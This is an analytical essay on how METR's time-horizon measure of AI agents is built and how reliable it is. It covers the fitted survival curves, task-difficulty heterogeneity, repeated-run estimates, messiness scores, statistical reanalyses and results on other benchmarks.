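However, the data barely favour one curve over another. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of Hamilton's language models, and METR's curve for the other seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each agent's results on that family from the rest. The Weibull curve and METR's usual curve did about equally well, but a version of METR's curve that gave every agent the same slope predicted best.

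Curves that agree in the middle can differ widely at the ends. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes on the half-life model, two and a half minutes on METR's curve with β = 1, and 12 seconds on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that determining which curve is right at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

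The fitted shape also depends on factors unrelated to how risk changes during a task. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Those figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If some tasks labelled eight hours really take three, and some labelled one hour also take three, success appears to depend less on length than it does. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseline times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

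A more basic problem, Hamilton warns, is that task length and task difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data. A success curve plotted against length therefore also reflects whatever else makes long tasks hard.

### A toy model of coupled parts

A toy model with invented failure rates illustrates how this affects the structural reading. It has two kinds of task, and a single mistake fails either kind. In the first, the parts are independent and the agent gets each part wrong 1% of the time. In the second, every part must agree with every other, and the agent gets each pair wrong 0.05% of the time.

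| | 48 parts | 96 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 0.99^48 = 62% | 0.99^96 = 38% |
| Mutually constrained parts | 0.9995^1,128 = 57% | 0.9995^4,560 = 10% |

The two kinds of task are about equally hard at 48 parts. Doubling the number of parts doubles the opportunities for error in the independent task but quadruples them in the constrained one, because the number of pairs rises from 1,128 to 4,560.

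How this looks on METR's chart depends on how long the tasks take people. If a person needs ten minutes for each part, whatever the structure, the 48-part tasks take eight hours and the 96-part tasks take 16. Success rates on the independent tasks then follow a half-life curve, while those on the constrained tasks follow a much steeper curve, close to a Weibull curve with κ = 2. Anyone with enough data could tell the two curves apart.

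But people have to check the pairs as well. Suppose instead that the constrained tasks take people about 25 seconds per pair. The 48-part task still takes eight hours, but the 96-part task now takes a little over 32 hours. The agent's risk of failure is about 0.12% per human minute on both, and its success rate follows a half-life curve with a half-life of 9.8 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for the independent tasks. We couldn't tell from the shape of either curve that one agent failed by mishandling single parts and the other by mishandling the links between them.

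If the agent's risk grows with the square of the number of parts and human time grows with the number of parts to the power a, the fitted κ is about 2/a. It is 2 when human time grows in proportion to the number of parts and 1 when it grows in proportion to the number of pairs. If human time grows faster than that, κ is below 1. The shape of the curve therefore shows how quickly a task's difficulty grows for agents relative to people. A constant hazard (κ = 1) is compatible with the structural reading as long as coupling affects agents and people in the same way.

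People's time probably doesn't usually grow as fast as the number of pairs. COCOMO II's average exponent for effort is only 1.10. If human time grew with the number of parts at that rate, a purely pairwise failure process would give a κ of about 1.8, three times the 0.6 that Ord reports for most agents. This gap looks like good evidence against the structural reading only if we treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

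### Tasks of the same length differ

Tasks of the same length are not equally hard, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon showed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) also finds wide differences in the difficulty of same-length tasks. Survival analysts use the term *frailty* for an unobserved multiplier that makes one case's hazard higher than another's.

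When some tasks are harder than others for an agent, its hazard (the rate at which it fails, given that it hasn't failed yet) can seem to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 42% on five-hour tasks. Someone who read these as one survival curve would conclude that the agent has a 27% chance of failing in the first hour, but only a 7% chance of failing in the fifth hour if it gets that far. The apparent drop comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on the easier kind.

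Demographers described this effect in the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to the original half-life paper. Hamilton's fits therefore may not rule out the constant-hazard hypothesis.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how little METR's curve can show. In the model, an agent's chance of success on a given task of length t is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Z is the task's frailty, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. This k differs from κ, which comes from fitting a single curve across many tasks. The curve on METR's chart is the average of p over all values of Z. In the simple case where the hazard is constant (k = 1) and frailties follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values are increasingly rare, that average is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's formula with β = 1. The half-life model can therefore be right about single tasks while METR's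 curve is right about the whole collection.

Zhao's general result is that a within-task shape k can produce METR's curve if and only if k is at least β. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the overall curve flatter than the curve for any one of them, never steeper, so the measured slope β is only a lower limit on k. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2), and the chart would look the same. If β is exactly 1, the hazard cannot fall, and if β is above 1, it must rise. In METR's results, β is usually at most 1.

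The same limit applies to Weibull fits, so a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. In one of Zhao's simulations, the usual fit gave a κ of 0.53 even though every task had a constant hazard.

These proofs show that the pairwise toy model, in which k is 2, is compatible with all the curves that seemed to rule it out. But the tasks must vary very widely in difficulty. When k is greater than β, the average frailty has to be infinite, so there are always some tasks on which the agent has almost no chance. This doesn't seem far-fetched, because GPT-5 failed every attempt at many tasks near its horizon.

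### Running the same task more than once

The agreement between METR's repeated runs of an agent on the same task contains information that the average success rate does not. Two runs on the same task share its frailty. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed is p², and squaring the formula for p doubles the exponent:

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

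Two runs are therefore as likely to both succeed on a task of length t as one run is to succeed on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), succeeding twice on a four-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on an eight-hour task. With k = 2, it is only as hard as succeeding once on a task of about five hours and 40 minutes. Comparing the single-run and two-run curves therefore gives k.

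For example, an agent with β = 0.8 succeeds in half of its single runs on tasks exactly as long as its horizon. Two runs would both succeed on 33% of these tasks if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. If runs agree often, the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Those differences then account for much of the flatness of METR's curve, and the curve for a single task must be steeper. GPT-5's results allow a rough check. It always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and had mixed results on another third. If it has an even chance on each task with mixed results, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of all the tasks near its horizon, close to the figure for k = 2.

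Zhao applied the method to all the runs METR has published, using both versions of the task suite. These are the estimates for four models on version 1.1, with Zhao's figures converted to k:

| Model | β from the curve | k from repeated runs | 95% interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |
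| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.4 |

Of the ten models on version 1.1 with horizons of at least 100 minutes, nine had intervals for k entirely above 1. So did all five models with horizons that long on the original suite. In nearly every variation of the analysis, no model had an interval entirely below 1. On this evidence, the declining hazard was an artefact of pooling unequal tasks.

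An anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, supports this. According to Zhao, it estimated the distribution of frailty from repeated runs, without assuming a particular form for it, and also found corrected shapes above 1. A third analysis, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, compared the 50% horizon for one run with the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time. The four-run horizon was about 2.3 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Zhao converts this to a k of about 1.6. The agreement between the three analyses shows that the result doesn't depend on one statistical method, but they all use METR's runs, so it may not hold for other tasks.

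The method also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. One is that two runs on a task have nothing in common except the task. If METR launches a group of runs together and a faulty server spoils all of them, their results agree for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and k comes out too high. Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs that started at different times. All five models on the original suite still had intervals above 1, but only three of the five that could be tested on version 1.1 did. A direct check found no sign of extra agreement within a batch, although it would usually have missed a modest amount.

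The source of the human times matters more. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR's baseliners had completed, none of the ten models on version 1.1 had an interval entirely above 1, but three of the five on the original suite did. Across all the models on version 1.1, the typical k was about 1.5 on the full set of tasks, 1.3 on those that people had completed and 1.0 on those with estimated times. Oddly, both subsets give lower values than the full set, and Zhao has not established why. Random errors in the human times probably don't explain the high values of k, because errors of the usual kind would push k down. The case against a declining hazard is therefore stronger than the case for a rising one.

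### The prefix assumption

Interpreting k as something that happens during a task is also difficult because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. To treat short and long tasks as one survival process, we have to assume that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a four-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

In the toy model, suppose again that each part takes a person ten minutes, and consider two agents that attempt the mutually constrained tasks. The first agent checks each new part against the parts it has already done, so early parts are easy because there is little to check them against. In a 96-part task, it gets through the first 48 parts 57% of the time, the same as if they were the whole task, so the prefix assumption holds. It gets through the remaining 48 in only 18% of those attempts, because its hazard rises as it works.

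The second agent has to take account of all the other parts from the start, perhaps because its first design decision has to suit all 96. Its hazard is the same at every step within a task but depends on the task's size. In the 96-part task, it gets through the first half 32% of the time and then the second half 32% of the time. The prefix assumption fails because the agent would have completed the same 48 parts 57% of the time if they had been a separate task.

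Both agents complete 57% of the 48-part tasks and 10% of the 96-part tasks. Someone who sees only whether each task succeeded would estimate k = 2 for both, which is wrong for the second. The anonymous paper makes the same point algebraically. If the hazard within a task has shape k, and whole tasks also get harder in proportion to their length raised to a power d, end-of-task results determine only the sum k + d. The sum is 2 + 0 for the first agent and 1 + 1 for the second.

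Zhao proves that this doesn't depend on the formulas. As long as success rates fall with length, we can draw a single survival curve through them, and that curve describes an imaginary agent for which the prefix assumption holds. This agent produces the same end-of-task results as the real one, so no statistical method can tell the two agents apart using only those results. Some results would refute the assumption, such as agents doing better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. But the most likely violation is that long tasks are harder from the beginning, and then the results would still fit a single survival curve, only a steeper one.

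A benchmark could test the assumption by recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, on tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. METR's published runs don't allow this comparison. Zhao made it with synthetic tasks, and the assumption failed.

A k of about 2 in METR's data could therefore mean that agents become more error-prone as they work, or that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time it takes people. Either would count against the simplest effort reading, in which every human minute carries the same risk. Coupling could cause both, as the two toy agents show. But an agent that became less reliable as its record of earlier work grew would also have a rising hazard, even on a list of 48 unrelated fixes.

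## How well human time predicts agent success on METR's software tasks

METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents, which is broadly true. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and fitted a straight line to those averages against the logarithm of human time. The fit had an R² of 0.83, so the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success.

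Much of that figure comes from the wide range of task lengths in the suite, from one second to 30 hours. If the scatter around the line is the same at every length, R² would be about 0.35 for tasks between ten minutes and eight hours, which span a third of the full range on a logarithmic scale. Human time is therefore much better at separating trivial tasks from day-long ones than at ranking the jobs a programmer might do in a week.

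The shortest tasks, METR's 66 atomic actions, also differ from the others in more than length. They are single steps, so they have no parts to keep consistent, and METR timed them differently, using its own staff and a timer that stopped as soon as the person chose an answer. The original GPT-4 passed 98% of the atomic actions, 23% of the HCAST tasks and none of the RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out the sharp drop in success rates between the atomic actions, which take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks. The HCAST tasks are longer and also have more structure, so the drop doesn't show which of the two makes tasks hard.

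Different models tend to fail the same tasks. The correlation between two models' success rates is about 0.7 on average, partly because long tasks are hard for all of them. To remove the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate its time horizon predicted, as a proportion of the prediction. These differences still had a correlation of 0.38 between models. Coupling could be one reason some tasks are unexpectedly hard for many models, but errors in the human times would also produce a correlation. If baseliners took three hours on a task that should take one, every model would seem to do surprisingly well on it.

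### Messiness

METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and saw that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information without being pointed to it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function, where each query counted against the agent. Kwa and colleagues turned these impressions into 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, which they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmarks and to affect agents' performance. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and each task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

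No factor counts how many parts of a task have to agree with one another. Six of them concern how actions and events within a task affect each other:

| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with other agents or services in real time, or manage several live processes in parallel |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
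| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner would be somewhat likely to make an early mistake that permanently lowers the score |
| Not easily resettable | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Limited resource | The agent must ration something it can't replenish, such as queries to a checker |
| Dynamic environment | The environment changes in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |

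The other ten factors include vague scoring rules, having no way to check an answer, unusual constraints and opponents that exploit weaknesses.

On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation not explained by length. On METR's curve with β = 1, making a task at an agent's horizon 1.4 times as long would lower success by the same amount. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. If the effect is linear, a task at the agent's horizon that scores 8 is as hard for it as a task of average messiness that takes people eight times as long.

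Kwa and colleagues estimated only the effect of the total score, so there are no separate figures for the six factors in the table. They probably contribute little to the effect, because most are rare in the suite. No task involves other autonomous agents, few HCAST tasks require careful use of a limited resource, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environments rarely change on their own. Most of the 8.1 points must then come from other factors, such as poor feedback. The messiness score also wouldn't distinguish the migration from the 48 unrelated fixes, since both could easily get the same score if they came from a real company and had no tests.

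The estimate may be too high for agents in general, because the researchers chose factors they already thought gave trouble to the models of the time. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few short ones are messy, so it is hard to separate the effects of messiness and length.

Success rates were lower on messier tasks but improved just as fast. On tasks under an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy group. For work inside the labs, however, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both findings could be right, because real research can be far messier than anything in the suite. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 for messiness.

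METR also ran a small experiment in which o1 succeeded more often on the version of a task that took humans longer. The original task was to find a fact in a collection of folders. METR replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. Baseliners then needed 53 minutes instead of 24. For o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, METR's curve with β = 1 predicts a fall in success from 62% to 42%, but its success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

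The reason seems to be that the original question mentioned an "AR report", while the document was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the question left out the name, it searched more widely. METR did only about a hundred runs across the two versions, so the rise could be chance, but a true fall of 20 points would be hard to reconcile with these results. The new file names slowed people's searches without adding any coupling. The experiment shows that human time can be a poor guide to difficulty, but it doesn't show how agents respond to structure.

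### Estimating difficulty from the agents' own results

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems could solve it, then checked how closely those estimates followed human time. They used METR's data on 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite.

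Their method comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In their fullest model, the chance that a system succeeds in a single run is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(βθ − α))

Here α is the system's ability, θ is the task's latent difficulty and β is a slope that all the systems share. The latent difficulty is a sum of three parts:

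θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into average difficulty for AI, and all 26 systems share it. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, so it can be steep at some task lengths and shallow at others, but it can't fall. The family effect represents what a group of similar tasks have in common, and the task effect represents anything else that makes a task harder or easier than its length suggests. If f is a straight line and both effects are zero, the model is METR's curve with the same slope for every agent.

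The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an agent with an eight-minute horizon, METR's curve with β = 1 predicts 80% success on two-minute tasks and 21% on 30-minute tasks. The flat stretch instead implies similar success rates on both. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

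One possible cause is overhead. On short tasks, METR's baseliners spent much of their time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, so differences in human time at these lengths may have little to do with the work itself. It's also possible that a typical 30-minute task has hardly more interacting parts than a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian note that where difficulty varies widely but not with human time, it may be unpredictable, or researchers may not yet have found what predicts it.

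A flexible curve can always fit existing data better, so they also tested their models on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. The full model and a simpler one, with the spline but no family or task effects, both scored better than the shared-slope version of METR's curve on all 12. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three methods gave nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch has little effect on current horizons.

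Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often a system's eight or so runs on the same task all succeed or all fail. If the chance of success depended only on the system and the human time, and the runs were otherwise independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. It actually happens 83% of the time. If a system has an even chance on a task, eight independent runs all have the same result less than 1% of the time, so borderline tasks should rarely produce such agreement. As with GPT-5, many tasks that look borderline from their human time are actually well within a system's reach or well beyond it.

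Giving each task its own difficulty explains some of the agreement between a system's runs on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian added another parameter for the remaining agreement, because a single ability and a single difficulty don't fully describe how a system and a task interact. Two systems of equal overall ability may do well on different tasks, for example because one handles coupling better and the other knows more about cybersecurity. A single scale of difficulty would hide this difference.

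Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising finding is that their ability scores, which have no time units, almost perfectly match the logarithms of METR's horizons once stretched and shifted to fit them (R² = 0.996). The scores matched METR's figures better than the time horizons from their own model did. They attribute this to f being close enough to a straight line overall, and to each system's score depending on its results across the whole suite. METR may therefore have been measuring general ability on these tasks without intending to.

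On this interpretation, the rising line on METR's chart is good evidence that AI is getting better at whatever makes these tasks hard. It doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the amount of work, the coupling or something else, because hours are only labels on the ability scale. Human time still affects the result, because it helped to estimate the tasks' difficulty and METR's horizons determined how far to stretch and shift the scores.

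Nguyen and Fithian tested whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether equal ratios of human time mean the same thing for short and long tasks. They assumed that human time has the same meaning in every task. That assumption is doubtful if people spend eight hours on separate fixes in one task and eight hours on coupled edits in another.

### Differences between tasks of the same length

Moss fitted a similar model and expressed each task's difficulty as an equivalent time: the time humans take on tasks that are, on average, equally hard for AI. A one-hour task with an equivalent time of five hours is as hard for AI as a typical five-hour task. Discussing the results, Moss said that a sizeable proportion of tasks had equivalent times 22 times their real length.

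Some of this spread must come from errors in the human times, but errors that large should be rare. In METR's March note on modelling assumptions, the statistician Alexander Barry estimates how far researchers' guesses typically are from measured times. If the errors follow the bell curve that Barry fitted on a logarithmic scale, only about one guess in 600 would be too short by a factor of 22. Measured times are more accurate than guesses. Real differences in difficulty therefore probably explain much of the spread, although Moss's model can't show what causes them.

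These differences matter most for high success rates. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third are as hard as eight-hour tasks, and a third are as easy as 7.5-minute tasks. With β = 1, the agent succeeds on 33% of the hard tasks and 97% of the easy ones, so its average across all one-hour tasks is 70%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy tasks raise it, because success on the easy tasks can't exceed 100%. If the agent's success rate on average tasks were 50%, the two effects would cancel out.

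Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss assumed that METR's figures applied to tasks of average difficulty, and concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so its figures are closer to the success rate on a random task. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. Barry, who had built a similar model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had treated guessed human times as if they had been measured. Errors in the guesses then look like real differences in difficulty, which pulls down the horizon for a random task.

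Moss also showed that METR's data can't determine how horizons will grow, because a straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fit the data about equally well. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028 and one of the accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches it.

### How sensitive horizons are to tasks and human times

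Barry's note also compared METR's usual curve with eleven alternatives. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others used smoothed averages of the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

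About 15% of the suite's tasks are public. When Barry removed them, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about twelve hours to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems.

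Even if the improvement is genuine, it shows how much a horizon can depend on one kind of work. In RE-Bench tasks, the agent tries to improve a score, such as a program's running time or a model's accuracy, and METR counts each task as eight hours long. An agent that becomes much better at optimisation gets a longer horizon, but it may be no better at a migration that takes a person eight hours.

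To estimate the effect of errors in the human times, Barry added artificial errors to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what the horizons would be with no errors. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes. When all agents shared the same slope, the horizon started at a little over eight hours and the correction reduced it by only 6%. Barry considers the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

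In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10%. The check also covered tasks with few baseliners and tasks that no baseliner completed. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%.

A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 207 days it would change when AI reaches any given horizon by only about eight months. However, a robust doubling time fits the effort and structural readings equally well. If longer tasks in the suite reliably have more coupling, agents that steadily improve at handling coupling will have steadily longer time horizons.

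### Criticisms of the task suite and METR's replies

The suite has few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculations took contractors eight hours or less. In early 2026 Barry estimated that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that with an interval this wide, there is too little data for reliable conclusions.

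Kwa largely agrees that individual horizons are uncertain. In METR's January note, he says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that the shortage of tasks over two hours is becoming a problem. He defends the project as an attempt to measure a trend. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so even large errors in single measurements have little effect on the long-run growth rate. Errors also tend to affect all models in the same direction, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more reliable than the horizons themselves.

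This defence is weaker for the faster growth since 2025, which depends on the longest tasks. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of these tasks have no baselines. If METR systematically estimates their human times too high or too low, it could misjudge how much growth has sped up. Estimation errors could also create false support for the structural reading. A researcher who leaves out the time people need to find and check dependencies will underestimate the length of coupled tasks. Agents will then seem to do worse on these tasks than the estimated length predicts, even if coupling affects agents and people equally.

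Another criticism in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* is that the suite's topics closely match the labs' priorities. Kwa acknowledges that labs can train on any task that a computer can score, and that they train extensively on such tasks. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the labs' training tasks, which he says is hard. Training on similar problems could increase success at every length and level of coupling. It could also hide an effect of coupling if the labs train on the same kinds of coupled tasks that METR uses.

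Witkin criticizes METR's choice of baseliners because people who knew the code would have been much faster. This criticism applies more to the length of the horizons than to their growth. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but he considers consistency most important. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the fastest or only the slowest baseline for each task that had at least two, and they describe their results as largely robust to such changes.

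Human baselines matter even more if the measure includes people's success rates as well as their times. METR's baseliners had a horizon of about an hour and a half by METR's own method. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares agents' success rates with people's at each task length instead of using one fixed rate for all lengths. Its author says in the comments that the resulting horizons are very sensitive to the baselines. A stronger set of baselines moved the estimated date for human-level performance from early to late 2026.

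METR's November 2026 update added more long tasks to address a shortage of them. Kinniment and colleagues include diagnostics for the time horizon with the results, and an appendix on how METR estimated difficulty and timed people. Newsroom America says the longest new tasks are *estimated* to take people far longer than those in the original suite, so the extension may still depend heavily on guesses. METR also tested judgement with tasks such as scoring philosophical arguments, on which the models did worse than people.

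Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flatter or steeper beyond the current range, so adding longer tasks doesn't guarantee that each doubling of human time will add the same difficulty as before. The relationship would become steeper if multi-day projects have much more coupling than one-day tasks and coupling is harder for agents than for people. It could become flatter if the extra days are mostly repetitive work.

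### No direct measure of coupling

Moss, Barry, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results without adding a direct measure of coupling. Nguyen and Fithian's model predicts difficulty from human time and task family alone, and Moss's from human time alone. ErnestScribbler examined uncertainty in the human times. Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty and suggests modelling the two separately because some tasks are messier than others. His note does not do this. Messiness is the closest thing to a structural measure in METR's data.

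A direct test could add a coupling score C to Nguyen and Fithian's formula for difficulty:

θ = f(log₂ t) + γC + family effect + task effect

If γ is positive, coupled tasks are harder for AI than other tasks that take people equally long, and if it is negative, they are easier. If γ is zero, human time already captures any effect of coupling. Most of the tasks are private, so METR would have to provide the scores, perhaps by having people rate the tasks, as it did for messiness.

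The suite is also too small to reliably detect a weak correlation between coupling and the remaining difficulty. If each of the 79 task families counts as one independent observation, the correlation would have to be about 0.3 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A positive γ wouldn't be conclusive either, because METR's human times contain errors and coupled tasks are probably longer on average. Suppose METR lists two tasks at four hours, one tightly coupled and the other a set of loosely related steps. Given the errors, the coupled task is more likely to be the one that actually takes longer. It would then tend to be harder for agents even if only the amount of work mattered, and the model would wrongly attribute the extra difficulty to coupling.

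## Whether the link with human time holds in other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. If human time measures difficulty in general, it should also predict AI success in other kinds of work. An agent might have a much shorter horizon in one field than in another, yet do worse on longer tasks in both. Human time would then still predict which tasks in a field are harder for the agent, but it couldn't be used to compare tasks from different fields. It would be more serious if longer tasks in a field were hardly any harder for the agent than shorter ones, because a horizon in that field would mean very little.

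### Nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR mostly relied on published scores and often had to estimate human times from rough evidence, such as the length of a recorded demonstration.

To check whether human time predicted success, METR measured how much the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) change when human time doubles. On METR's software tasks, the odds are multiplied by about 1.8. METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if this multiplier was less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

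In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming puzzles, similar to their horizons on METR's software tasks. On visual computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing about as fast but around two years behind. In self-driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. By that measure, Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its horizon.

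Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap in computer use. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts, often after the agent had planned the right steps. An agent that can't hit a button will fail even a two-minute task with few parts, so its short horizon isn't evidence about effort or coupling. METR doubts that clicks are the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success fell with human time as steeply as on its software tasks.

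Human time can also understate differences in difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, AI models' success fell much more steeply with human time than on METR's own software tasks. METR estimated that hard puzzles take people five times as long as easy ones, but they would have to take about 40 times as long for the slopes to match. METR suspects that the hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length.

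### Video length and freelance prices

METR excluded video benchmarks because the length of a video barely predicted success. On one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

Irrelevant footage might have hidden a stronger effect, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, whose creators marked the parts of each video needed to answer each question. Each doubling in the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. METR thinks this is because a question takes about the same number of steps to answer however long the video is.

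These results show that the amount of material in a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. They are a weak test of the link between difficulty and human time, because a person can skip through an hour of video and answer a question about it in a few minutes. METR found no readily available data on how long people take to answer the questions.

The price of a job is another imperfect substitute for human time. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that paid over $1 million in total. METR reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly correlated with a job's price. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to require much the same skills as its own software tasks, and Kwa still had no explanation in January 2026.

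A price reflects hourly rates and the client's urgency as well as the expected hours, and clients may misjudge how long a job will take. The result shows that human time failed to predict success on real programming work only if prices track working time well. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would show whether they do.

### Thousands of everyday work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested the link across nearly the whole range of American occupations. From the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, they took those where a language model could, by GPT-4's estimate, save a worker at least 10% of their time. They used GPT-5 to write short, realistic examples of each task, then had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them in up to 700 words.

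People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The study includes 60,845 ratings of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The raters also reported how long each task would take a person, and half of the tasks would take more than two and three-quarter hours.

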